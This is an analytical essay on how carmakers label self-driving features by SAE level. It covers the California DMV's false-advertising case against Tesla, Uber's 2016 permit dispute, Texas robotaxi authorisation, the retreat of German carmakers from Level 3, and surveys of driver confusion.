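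Tesla made Autopilot's SAE level harder for buyers to find. According to InsideEVs, around September 2019 the company removed a statement from its support site that classed Autopilot as Level 2. InsideEVs could not tell whether Tesla wanted to avoid jargon or was rebranding the product.

On 21 April 2021 Acosta wrote to Williams again. He recorded Tesla's assurance that City Streets was Level 2, "notwithstanding other public messaging", and encouraged the company to tell the public clearly that drivers had to keep watching the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) notes that he sent the letter four days after a fatal Tesla crash in Texas in which police said nobody was in the driver's seat. The earliest advertisement in the DMV's later case against Tesla dates from 28 May, about five weeks after the letter.

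### The case against the names

In July 2022 the California DMV brought two formal accusations against Tesla, one against its licence to make cars and one against its licence to sell them. The DMV's later press releases give the date as November 2023. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which concerns the licence to sell cars, cites Tesla's website as it appeared on five dates. It objects to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to the statement that Tesla had designed the system to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

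That last claim has a specific meaning because design intent sets the SAE level, and Tesla was telling buyers that it had designed the system to need nothing from the driver. Another passage on the website described a whole journey. If the owner gets in and says nothing, the car works out the destination from their calendar. It drives there through city streets and motorways, drops the owner at the entrance, parks itself and comes back at a tap on the phone. A car that parks with nobody inside would be at least Level 4.

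Tesla's website also carried a disclaimer that the features then available "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV believed the disclaimer did not cure the violation, because it contradicted the claims it accompanied.

Tesla tried to have the case dismissed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Juliet Cox, the administrative law judge, refused in June 2024 because the DMV was entitled to present its evidence first. She heard the case from 21 to 25 July 2025. According to WardsAuto, Tesla faced a possible 30-day halt to sales and orders to compensate owners and change its marketing.

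An administrative law judge in California proposes a decision, which the agency can then adopt or modify. Cox's proposal of 20 November 2025 found both names misleading and recommended suspending both licences for 30 days. She wrote that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* (2026). She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

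On 16 December the department accepted her findings but softened the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so the company's Californian factory could keep running, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It also gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect, though several news reports said 90. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told reporters that the company was very important to the state and that he wanted to give it "one more chance", according to E&E News' *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales*.

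In January 2026 Tesla discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would not lose its licences. Tesla had also stopped selling "Full Self-Driving" for a single payment of $8,000 and now offered it only by monthly subscription. Electrek points out that a subscription does not depend on a promise that the car will one day drive itself. Tesla could therefore keep selling the feature without adding customers who had paid in advance for a driverless car.

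Tesla lost this case but served no suspension. The accusation had also raised the possibility of restitution to people who had lost money, but the DMV announced only suspensions as penalties. Apart from legal fees and damage to its reputation, Tesla lost almost nothing over advertising that the DMV first recorded in May 2021, and it had nearly five years to collect revenue under the old names. A company that expects a warning and a grace period before any punishment has little reason to choose a plain name at the start. A month without sales in California would have been expensive, though, and the threat of it did eventually change Tesla's wording.

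### Tesla's defences

At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers argued that the company said so often that drivers must supervise that nobody could be misled. The argument has also succeeded in a lawsuit that investors brought against Tesla and Musk over statements about the technology's safety. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the investors in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the judges relied partly on Tesla's statements that the system needed a "fully attentive driver". They reasoned that Musk's claims, read alongside those statements, meant only that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it.

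Cox had reached a different conclusion from similar disclosures less than two weeks earlier, but under a different law. The investors had to show that particular statements were false in context. The California law Cox applied forbids carmakers and dealers to advertise with untrue or misleading statements, and an advertisement can mislead people even if a careful reader would have found the correction further down the page.

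Tesla's lawyers also said that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. By calling the name unambiguously false, Cox rejected that reading. But in 2024 a federal judge hearing a buyers' lawsuit dismissed claims about what the cars would do at an "unspecified time", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Stay ADvised* (2024), because the complaint did not allege that Tesla had promised full autonomy by a particular date or knew that its timetable was unrealistic. The ruling gives companies a reason to keep their promises about future autonomy vague.

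Musk did give dates, but as expressions of confidence. Acosta's notes support both sides. They suggest that in March 2021 at least one Tesla engineer thought Musk's tweet was wrong. They also record Tesla saying it could not tell whether the cars would reach Level 5 that year, which is different from knowing they wouldn't.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) describes two further arguments Tesla made that year. The company said the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since Tesla introduced them in 2014 and 2016, and had waited too long to object. It also said the case violated its First Amendment right to free speech.

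The complaint about delay has some merit. The DMV had corresponded with Tesla about these products in detail, and a company might reasonably take years of silence about a name as permission to use it. But the DMV accepted only the Level 2 classification in those letters, and in April 2021 Acosta at least hinted in a letter that the advertising troubled the agency. American constitutional law does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so the free speech defence works only if Tesla is right that its names misled nobody. Tesla was found to have broken the law despite both arguments.

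Tesla is still contesting that finding. It sued the DMV in California's Superior Court in a complaint dated 13 February 2026, four days before the department closed the matter (case number 26STCP00629, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*). According to ArcaMax, Tesla calls the decision "factually wrong" and "legally flawed" and wants the right to use both names again. It argues that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused about whether they had to supervise the car. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

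Some of the evidence of confusion presented at the hearing came from Tesla itself. Electrek reports that the company hired a polling expert, whose survey showed that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names. Electrek's coverage of the dispute is openly hostile to Tesla, and the result might look different if read alongside the survey's questions. If the figure is roughly right, Tesla can fairly say that most buyers understood the product, though the DMV would be right to reply that a third is a lot of drivers.

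Buyers who want their money back have had less success against Tesla than the DMV has. They are suing over Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Ninth Circuit stopped thousands of Californians from suing together because they could not show that all of them had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case continues. But few people will sue a carmaker alone over several thousand dollars, so the ruling reduces the amount Tesla can expect to pay for making the statement.

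### Advertising to older drivers

Since Tesla changed the name, U.S. buyers have seen "Supervised" next to "Full Self-Driving". (In Europe, Tesla has dropped "Full Self-Driving".) Some of the company's 2026 advertising relies more on the people in it than on the name. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a video Tesla posted in July, in which Lois, a 93-year-old woman in San Diego, uses the feature to run errands and visit her family. "I don't have to wait for someone," she says. In March, Tesla had reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying the feature in a Cybertruck, adding that it "can give you back your freedom". Musk wrote that the feature "enables safer mobility for senior citizens".

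Tesla still says on its support pages that the driver must monitor the road and that no part of the system replaces an attentive person at the wheel. So the level it filed with regulators has not changed, and the feature's name is now consistent with that level. Tesla never says in its advertisements that the car drives itself, but it does suggest that the feature gives mobility to people who would otherwise wait for a lift, including some who have stopped driving because they can no longer do it safely.

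Osmonbekov cites University of Iowa research that found drivers aged 75 to 84 were more often at fault in crashes at traffic signals than those aged 45 to 64, perhaps because of poorer eyesight or slower reactions. NHTSA has been investigating reports of Teslas running red lights with the feature engaged. An older driver who supervises it may therefore have to catch its mistakes in situations where such drivers already have more trouble. Brian White, a car-crash lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the people who would benefit most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. He also thought the campaign could expose Tesla to liability. White makes a living from such claims, but his point about supervision follows from the definition of Level 2, which requires the driver to supervise the system.

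None of this proves that the feature makes older people less safe. Lois may be an excellent driver, and someone who drives competently but tires easily could benefit from help with steering and braking. Finding out would require crash rates for older drivers with and without the feature, which the advertisements do not include.

### What the record shows about motive

The simplest explanation for the gap is that Tesla filed an accurate level and advertised an inflated one. The DMV also made its own assessment. TechYes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter* describes an early 2022 letter in which Gordon said the department had seen the beta demonstrated several times, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and concluded that it was Level 2. At a demonstration in November 2020, the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own".

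Williams had told the DMV that even the finished feature would need a supervisor, and the list of things it could not recognise makes that easy to believe, though a poor demonstration does not settle the SAE level by itself. The best evidence against him is Musk's account of a single system that would gradually become driverless. If Musk was describing the real plan, Tesla was testing an early driverless car without a permit; otherwise, he was giving investors the wrong idea about the beta. Either way, the $10,000 price and Tesla's pitch to investors, which depended on robotaxis, offer an obvious commercial explanation for the bold claims.

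Tesla may also have wanted to avoid the permit system. In its letters, it repeatedly cited the DMV's definition of an autonomous vehicle, and the agency kept asking when Tesla's system would meet it. Even in a sympathetic 2021 article, Electrek described "a company actively trying to avoid being regulated". It added that Tesla said it tested its autonomous system on private roads in California and in other states, where it did not have the same duty to disclose results. But an honest maker of a Level 2 feature would have written much the same letters, since it would not need a permit either.

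The evidence that liability shaped the filing is even weaker. Acosta's notes and the passages journalists have quoted from the letters contain nothing about who would pay for a crash. Tesla insisted that drivers were responsible for responding to the system's mistakes, which would help Tesla in court, but any accurate description of a Level 2 feature includes that point.

Liability is easier to see in Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV. Tesla had already changed its wording and kept its licences, but it still went to court to overturn the official finding of false advertising. Electrek suggests that people injured in crashes could use the finding against Tesla, which already faced a $243 million verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla may also believe that the decision is wrong, and it wants its old names back. But these reasons for contesting an advertising finding explain little about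 why Tesla had filed City Streets as Level 2 five years earlier.

Tesla's system in California in 2020 was not very capable, so the case is weak evidence on whether companies claim a low level for a capable system. Better evidence would come from a company that could credibly file at either level, or from one that changed its filing when the rewards changed. Tesla did the latter when it filed at Level 4 in Texas to run taxis without drivers.

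## How companies relabel or redesign systems around a legal boundary

A company that runs into a legal boundary can either relabel its system or redesign it. Only a redesign changes the human's job, but someone who sees just the new level on a form can't tell which the company did.

### Uber in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvo XC90s that it had converted to drive themselves, each with an operator at the wheel. California already required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and Uber had not applied for one. According to Fortune (2016), twenty other companies held the permit, including Google, Ford and Tesla.

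California's definition of an autonomous vehicle covered cars with the "capability" to drive while nobody was actively controlling or monitoring them. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, the head of Uber's self-driving work repeatedly called the company's cars "self-driving Ubers" but argued that they did not meet this definition because someone had to monitor them at all times. He compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, which Californians used without a permit, and pointed out that state law expressly excluded driver assistance. He also denied that Uber was looking for a loophole.

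Brian Soublet, the California DMV's chief counsel, had written to Levandowski on the day of the launch that Uber was testing autonomous vehicles illegally. In the letter, reprinted in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016), he quoted Uber's own publicity about "state-of-the-art self-driving technology" and its plan to improve that technology through real-world driving. Permit holders had to train their test drivers, show that they could pay for harm, and report collisions and any times they disengaged the automation for safety. Two days later Neri and Tigno (2016), in *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, wrote on behalf of the state's attorney general that they would seek an injunction if Uber did not remove the cars.

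Uber based its argument on what its cars could do that week, while Soublet focused on what the company was trying to build. J3016 supports Soublet because it gives a test vehicle the level of the intended production version. But California's rule depended on capability, so Uber had a respectable argument under its wording. Techdirt's *Uber And California DMV Fight Over Definition Of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) suggested that the DMV might be stretching its regulation after the fact, and that it was treating Uber differently because of the company's reputation.

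Under Uber's reading, which exempted cars that required monitoring, almost no company would have needed a testing permit. Companies put test drivers in prototypes because the prototypes may need them. The twenty permit holders had 130 cars and more than 480 test drivers between them, and any of those companies could have said that its cars required monitoring.

Uber had been making the argument privately to the DMV since September 2016, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*. The argument failed within a week of the launch. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars on the ground that they weren't marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving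 cars to Arizona after California demands permit*).

In March 2017 Uber took the California permit after all, which Fortune (2017) called a concession. The permit covered two Volvos and 48 backup drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*, and Uber did not plan to carry passengers immediately.

Uber's refusal to get the permit is better explained by the reporting requirement than by liability. Reports of collisions and disengagements would have let rivals and journalists see how often the cars needed help. Liability is a poor explanation because Uber owned the cars and supplied the people at the wheel, and an employer usually has to pay when its employees injure someone at work. Calling the cars driver assistance would have moved little of that cost to anyone else. Nor was Uber trying to save the permit fee, which was $150. It may simply have disliked conceding the regulator's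 authority, and Levandowski called the refusal a matter of principle.

Four years after Uber, Tesla made much the same argument to the DMV about City Streets, and the DMV accepted it. But Tesla said its finished feature would still need a supervising driver, which Uber could hardly have said because it was developing a taxi service without drivers.

### What Texas requires of a driverless taxi

Texas law gives companies a reason to claim a higher level. *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it can carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The authorisation is for an "automated motor vehicle", meaning one with a system capable of Level 4 or Level 5 operation as defined in J3016. A company with a Level 2 or Level 3 system therefore can't collect driverless fares.

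News reports often say that companies must certify their cars as Level 4. They do so only indirectly, because the level is part of the definition and the required statement doesn't mention it. Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what an applicant must acknowledge about each vehicle:

- It can obey Texas traffic law.
- It has a recording device.
- Its automated driving system complies with federal law.
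- It can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails.
- It has a Texas registration and title.
- It has the required insurance.

The fourth item comes closest to the definition of Level 4, where the system handles fallback by itself. The applicant must also certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the car.

If the application is in order, the department must approve it. There is no fee, and the authorisation never expires, though the company must report material changes within 30 days. Neither the statute nor the department's list requires test results. California requires test miles and failure records before a carmaker can deploy an ordinary passenger car.

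The state may suspend or restrict a company's authorisation if a car is unsafe and has seriously injured someone, or probably will. But it must first give the company time to fix the problem and certify that it has done so. A company that loses its authorisation can ask for a hearing, and gets the authorisation back automatically if the hearing doesn't take place in time. The state can act faster when a company fails to update its documents, because it may then suspend the company immediately.

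Filing at a higher autonomy level brings some legal responsibility. Under the new Texas provisions, the system counts as the vehicle's operator while it is engaged, and the authorisation holder receives any traffic ticket. The older law treated the system's owner as the operator, but "solely" for judging compliance with traffic law. The new text drops "solely", so a court might also treat the system as the operator in an injury case. Software can't pay damages, and the new provisions don't specify who would have to pay them.

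### Forty-two Model Ys

The authorisation requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, and Texas published its first list of vehicles the same day. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that Tesla had registered 42 vehicles and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, 577. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reported that Tesla had told regulators most of its cars were Level 2 and had not explained how it came to certify any of its Austin fleet as Level 4. According to the Miami Herald, all 42 were Model Ys, which Tesla also sells to the public.

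J3016 levels apply to features and don't measure capability, so The Next Web posed the wrong question when it asked whether the same vehicles had different capability levels in different jurisdictions. An owner in Austin who drives to work in a Model Y with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" engaged has to watch the road, so that feature is Level 2. If another Model Y carries a paying passenger with nobody at the wheel, stays within an approved area, and can stop safely by itself when something fails, its feature is Level 4. Both filings can therefore be correct even if the two cars were built on the same day.

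#### Hardware and software

Musk has said that they have the same hardware. Electrek reports that he repeated this on an earnings call, shortly before Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the company had not solved unsupervised driving on that hardware. This would count against the Level 4 filing only if the problem was still unsolved in May 2026.

The robotaxis' software differed from the customers' software, at least at first. In July 2025 the robotaxis were running a separate branch, which Tesla had called "unsupervised", according to Notebookcheck. Electrek quoted Musk as saying this version would "merge to main branch soon". It also noted that the Austin service worked only inside a limited area for which Tesla was optimising the software, with support from remote staff. Electrek argued that Tesla couldn't offer such support to its whole customer fleet. Notebookcheck's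 *Tesla launching paid Robotaxi fleet for HW4 owners OTA* later described a plan to merge the robotaxi software with version 14 of the customers' software. It is unclear how much the two still differed when Tesla registered the 42 cars.

A full merger would not make either filing false. The same program would be Level 4 when Tesla's customers sat in the back and Level 2 when they sat in the front. But the difference would depend on the operating area, the remote support and Tesla's instructions, all of which Tesla controls.

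#### Remote help

In a letter of 26 March 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla said that its robotaxis' automated driving system could perform the dynamic driving task without remote assistance, and that remote staff stepped in only when the system or a rider requested help. Staff can then send the car guidance or change its path. As a last resort, they can drive it remotely, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph.

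Waymo wrote that it doesn't use remote drivers. Its staff respond to requests from the car's software, which can reject their advice. The company has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training. About 70 of its assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Tesla named its two assistance centres but gave no staff numbers.

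Tesla's arrangement is compatible with Level 4. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, but an employee can move the stopped car out of the way afterward. An employee who watched every trip remotely, ready to brake, would be doing the job of a Level 2 driver.

Outsiders can't check how much the cars depend on this help. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned, including Tesla and Waymo, refused to say how often remote staff intervene. The report also cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. So human error can lead to a driving error even when a company's remote staff only give advice.

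#### Supervision in the car

Tesla launched its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. It reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in roughly the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that the first rides without monitors took place on 22 January 2026, in what Elluswamy called "a few" of the cars. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* describes a rider's video from the same week showing the monitors following in another car. In August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet now appeared to be driving itself.

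In its March letter to Markey, Tesla said it had operated a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but did not mention that a Tesla employee sat in the front of the cars for the first seven months. By contrast, Uber had argued that its cars were not autonomous because they had a human monitor. J3016's prototype rule would put both companies' cars at Level 4, but an ordinary reader of Tesla's letter would probably assume that nobody sat in the front.

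The service has grown quickly since May. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that it has spread to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The claim is hard to assess because Tesla chose the word "notable". The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in November that cars in Dallas alone had covered 608,130 miles without monitors by 18 October. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) puts Tesla's registered Texas fleet at 1,507 vehicles and Waymo's at 1,321, though some registered cars may not be carrying passengers yet.

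On this evidence, Level 4 was probably a fair description of at least some of the 42 cars in May, and Level 2 was still right for the cars Tesla's customers drove. Tesla had begun removing the monitors four months before Texas required an authorisation, so it had changed the human's job as well as the label. The Texas procedure is weak because a company whose cars depended on constant remote supervision could have signed the same six acknowledgements, and the department would have had no test results to check them against.

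In early 2026, Tesla still had a human driver in each of its San Francisco Bay Area cars because it had no permit to operate them without one. Carscoops (2026) called this simply a ride-hailing service. To offer its Austin service in California, Tesla would have had to pass the state's tests, whereas Texas required only a form.

The Texas filing is weaker evidence about liability than it seems. In the profit model, only the higher level brings in fares, and permits cost almost nothing. The company's share of crash costs probably rises very little, because Tesla owned and ran the first robotaxis itself and would be the obvious party to sue with or without an employee on board. By contrast, a carmaker selling to private owners can, at Level 2, blame a driver who doesn't work for it.

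### The Cybercab inquiry

More than half of the Tesla vehicles on the November list were Cybercabs, which the company designed as two-seat robotaxis without a permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 1,000 of them on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first ones into commercial service in Austin.

The inquiry concerns Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the data behind Tesla's certification, including how far the company relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to a car without conventional controls. Whether the Cybercab is SAE Level 4 is a separate question that the inquiry does not address.

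The inquiry could still matter in Texas, where applicants must acknowledge that their automated driving system complies with the same federal standards. Tesla can sell a Model Y as a supervised car in one state and run it as a robotaxi in another, but it can't put a driver in a Cybercab and call it Level 2, because the Cybercab lacks the controls a driver would need.

### The rise and withdrawal of Level 3

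Private cars offer better evidence about liability, and German carmakers have moved to lower autonomy levels in them. The first was Audi, which in 2017 announced a Level 3 traffic-jam feature for its A8 saloon. The feature would drive at up to 60 km/h on motorways while the driver did something else. Audi abandoned the plan in 2020 without activating the feature for customers. Germany had already changed its traffic law to allow such driving, but the United Nations did not adopt rules for approving Level 3 systems until June 2020, so Audi would have struggled to get approval whatever it thought about liability.

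#### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 as an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* says German regulators had allowed it to drive at up to 95 km/h since the end of 2024. On the motorway the driver could watch a film or read a book, as long as they were ready to take over.

The American version, which followed in late 2023, was more limited. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it worked only on certain stretches of highway in California and Nevada, at speeds of up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, with readable lane markings. Customers had to order a car with the right hardware and pay $2,500 a year. A commuter who spent two hours a week in traffic that met all those conditions would pay about $24 for each hour of looking away.

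Mercedes-Benz promised to take responsibility for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, but as MacRae and Khan noted, it excluded crashes in which the driver had failed in a duty of care. This is narrower than accounts of Level 3 often suggest when they say that the manufacturer, or even the car, becomes legally responsible whenever the system is on. The promise would cover a crash in which the system hit a stationary car that it should have recognised, but not one in which the driver ignored a request to take over and kept watching a film. It is less clear whether it would cover a crash in which the driver responded a few seconds too late or overlooked an obvious sign that the system was no longer suited to the road. No court appears to have settled such a case.

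In Germany, Mercedes-Benz's promise also made little difference to victims, who could claim from the insurer of the car's keeper anyway. It mattered more to the driver, who might otherwise be blamed, and to an insurer hoping to recover its money from the company. Product-liability law would already have made Mercedes-Benz pay for many defects, so the promise may have reassured people more than it increased what the company owed.

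#### BMW Personal Pilot L3

BMW followed in March 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series, and dropped it from the new version of the car in April 2026. Its replacement is a supervised system from the electric iX3. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* allows a direct comparison:

| | Personal Pilot L3 | Motorway Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 3 | 2 |
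| Top speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450 in the iX3, including some city functions |
| May the driver look away? | Yes, if ready to take over | No |
| May the driver let go of the wheel? | Yes | Yes |
| Where BMW can offer it | Mainly Germany | 60 countries |

The Level 2 system works at higher speeds and in far more places than Personal Pilot, and costs about a quarter as much. It can change lanes when the driver glances at the mirror. The buyer loses only the permission to stop watching the road in slow motorway traffic.

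#### Level 2+ and Level 2++

Mercedes-Benz announced its own withdrawal in January 2026, a few weeks before BMW's became public. It replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a system it calls "Level 2++" that can steer through city traffic and follow a navigation route from door to door.

J3016 has no "Level 2+" or "Level 2++", and the plus signs don't change the driver's duties. More plus signs don't mean less work for the driver, either. BMW's system, which heise online and electrive categorize as "Level 2+", lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, while Dnistran says drivers using the Mercedes "Level 2++" system in the city have to keep theirs on it. With these labels, a company can tell buyers that a system does more than ordinary Level 2 without taking on any of the duties that begin at Level 3.

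These systems are redesigned as well as relabeled. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that moving the new system up to Level 3 would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power, so that the car could keep driving safely after a part failed. Without that equipment, the system needs an attentive driver who can take over at once if, for example, the steering fails. Mercedes-Benz is therefore classifying the system accurately, not underclaiming, when it calls it Level 2.

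### Cost, demand or liability

The companies themselves give commercial reasons for leaving Level 3. BMW cited limited benefit to customers. According to S&P Global, its head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged. Stellantis, which shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, named high cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest. A Mercedes-Benz spokesman, Tobias Mueller, said the company's old system offered customers too little, and the company complained to WardsAuto about having to certify it state by state in America.

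S&P Global's analysts accept most of this but put more weight on the law. They write that "liability is the reason" the two levels have taken different paths, because the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward. That overstates the manufacturer's liability under German law. But carmakers have a motive for not mentioning liability, since admitting that they feared paying for their systems' crashes would invite buyers to wonder how many crashes they expected.

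The timing supports the companies' account. Mercedes-Benz and BMW launched Level 3 in Germany under the same basic liability rules as when they withdrew it. If those rules made Level 3 unprofitable, the companies could have worked that out before launching. After the launch, they learned how few people would pay €6,000 for the option, and a cheaper supervised system became available that they could sell in dozens of countries. Both changes made Level 3 less attractive, even without any new fear of lawsuits.

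Liability could still have reduced demand by leading companies to limit the systems to narrow conditions, which made them hard to sell. S&P Global says the speed caps and road restrictions persisted because manufacturers bore the liability, whereas Dnistran blames regulation. United Nations rules now permit Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, yet BMW stopped at 60 km/h and Mercedes-Benz at 95. A car has about 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 60, so a company might hesitate to accept responsibility for crashes at the higher speed. It might also lack sensors with enough range. If fear of liability kept the systems slow, it contributed to weak demand, so liability and weak demand are less separate as explanations than the companies and analysts suggest.

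Mercedes-Benz's decision to leave out redundant steering and brakes could reflect either cost or legal concerns. It saved money, but a company that had already decided against Level 3 for legal reasons would have left them out too. There would be stronger evidence of legal concerns if a carmaker fitted all the equipment for Level 3, charged a price that covered it, and still kept the driver responsible.

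Some of the best evidence is probably in the companies' own accounts. Comparing the money they set aside for each Level 3 car's crashes with the cost of its sensors and redundant parts would show which worried them more. Sales at different prices would also help. Demand alone could explain the withdrawal of Drive Pilot if few people wanted it even at the price of BMW's Level 2 package. Otherwise, the next thing to examine would be the company's hardware costs and expected claims for each car.

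Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described Mercedes-Benz and BMW in November 2026 as having left Level 3 only for now. Mercedes-Benz is developing a version for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), and S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better computers to make future systems more viable. If Mercedes-Benz starts selling that version in Germany under the current liability rules, cost and usefulness will appear to have been the first generation's main obstacles. If the system is ready but the company waits for the law to change, the analysts will have the better case.

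## What mismatched labels do to drivers, and how courts divide the blame

With Mercedes-Benz and BMW back at Level 2, most automated features that private buyers can order require the driver to keep watching the road. A feature's name may affect how well the driver does this and, after a crash, how a jury divides the blame between the driver and the company.

### What drivers think a name allows

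The best-known evidence on names comes from a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the results from a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five names for Level 2 systems, chosen at random, and asked whether various activities would be safe while the system was on. They did not name the carmaker or describe the system.

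According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent of those asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system. No more than 33 percent said the same about any other name. Six percent thought they could nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other systems. Roughly 800 people answered for each name, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

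Respondents both overestimated and underestimated what the systems allowed. Only 27 percent thought they could let go of the wheel with "Super Cruise", according to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, yet it was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go. It used a camera to check that they were looking ahead.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of Tesla owners. That is a fair objection, since few of the people surveyed had ever used such a system, and what they gave was a first impression. IIHS later surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, roughly 200 for each. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the results, which rank the systems differently:

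| System | Heard only the name: hands off the wheel is safe (2018) | Regular users: comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| Nissan ProPilot Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Cadillac Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |

The columns report answers to different questions, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, Super Cruise went from last to first, and its name can't be the reason. Cadillac designed it for hands-free driving and advertised it with drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise users were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35. A name seems to matter most before someone has driven the car. After that, drivers probably learn more from how the system behaves than from what it's called.

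Even a well-named system can confuse people. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos of the dashboard display in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. Most could not tell what was happening when the system had not detected a car ahead because the car was still out of range. A short training session helped them notice when lane centring was inactive, but they often still did not understand why. The E-Class system was called Drive Pilot, a name Mercedes-Benz later reused for its Level 3 system.

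The evidence above concerns what people believe or say they do. Reports of lockouts are closer to evidence of behaviour, because Autopilot and Super Cruise both lock out drivers who ignore warnings. About 40 percent of the two systems' users told IIHS that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, but some of them had mistaken a temporary suspension for a lockout.

### Why a better system is harder to supervise

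Drivers can stop paying attention even when advertising hasn't encouraged them to. Cassandra Burke Robertson's *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (2024) describes how Google let employees commute in cars with an experimental highway assistant in 2013. Cameras in the cars recorded one person working on a laptop, another putting on makeup, and a third sleeping for 27 minutes at about 60 mph. Nobody crashed, but Google gave up on the product and concentrated on the driverless system that became Waymo's.

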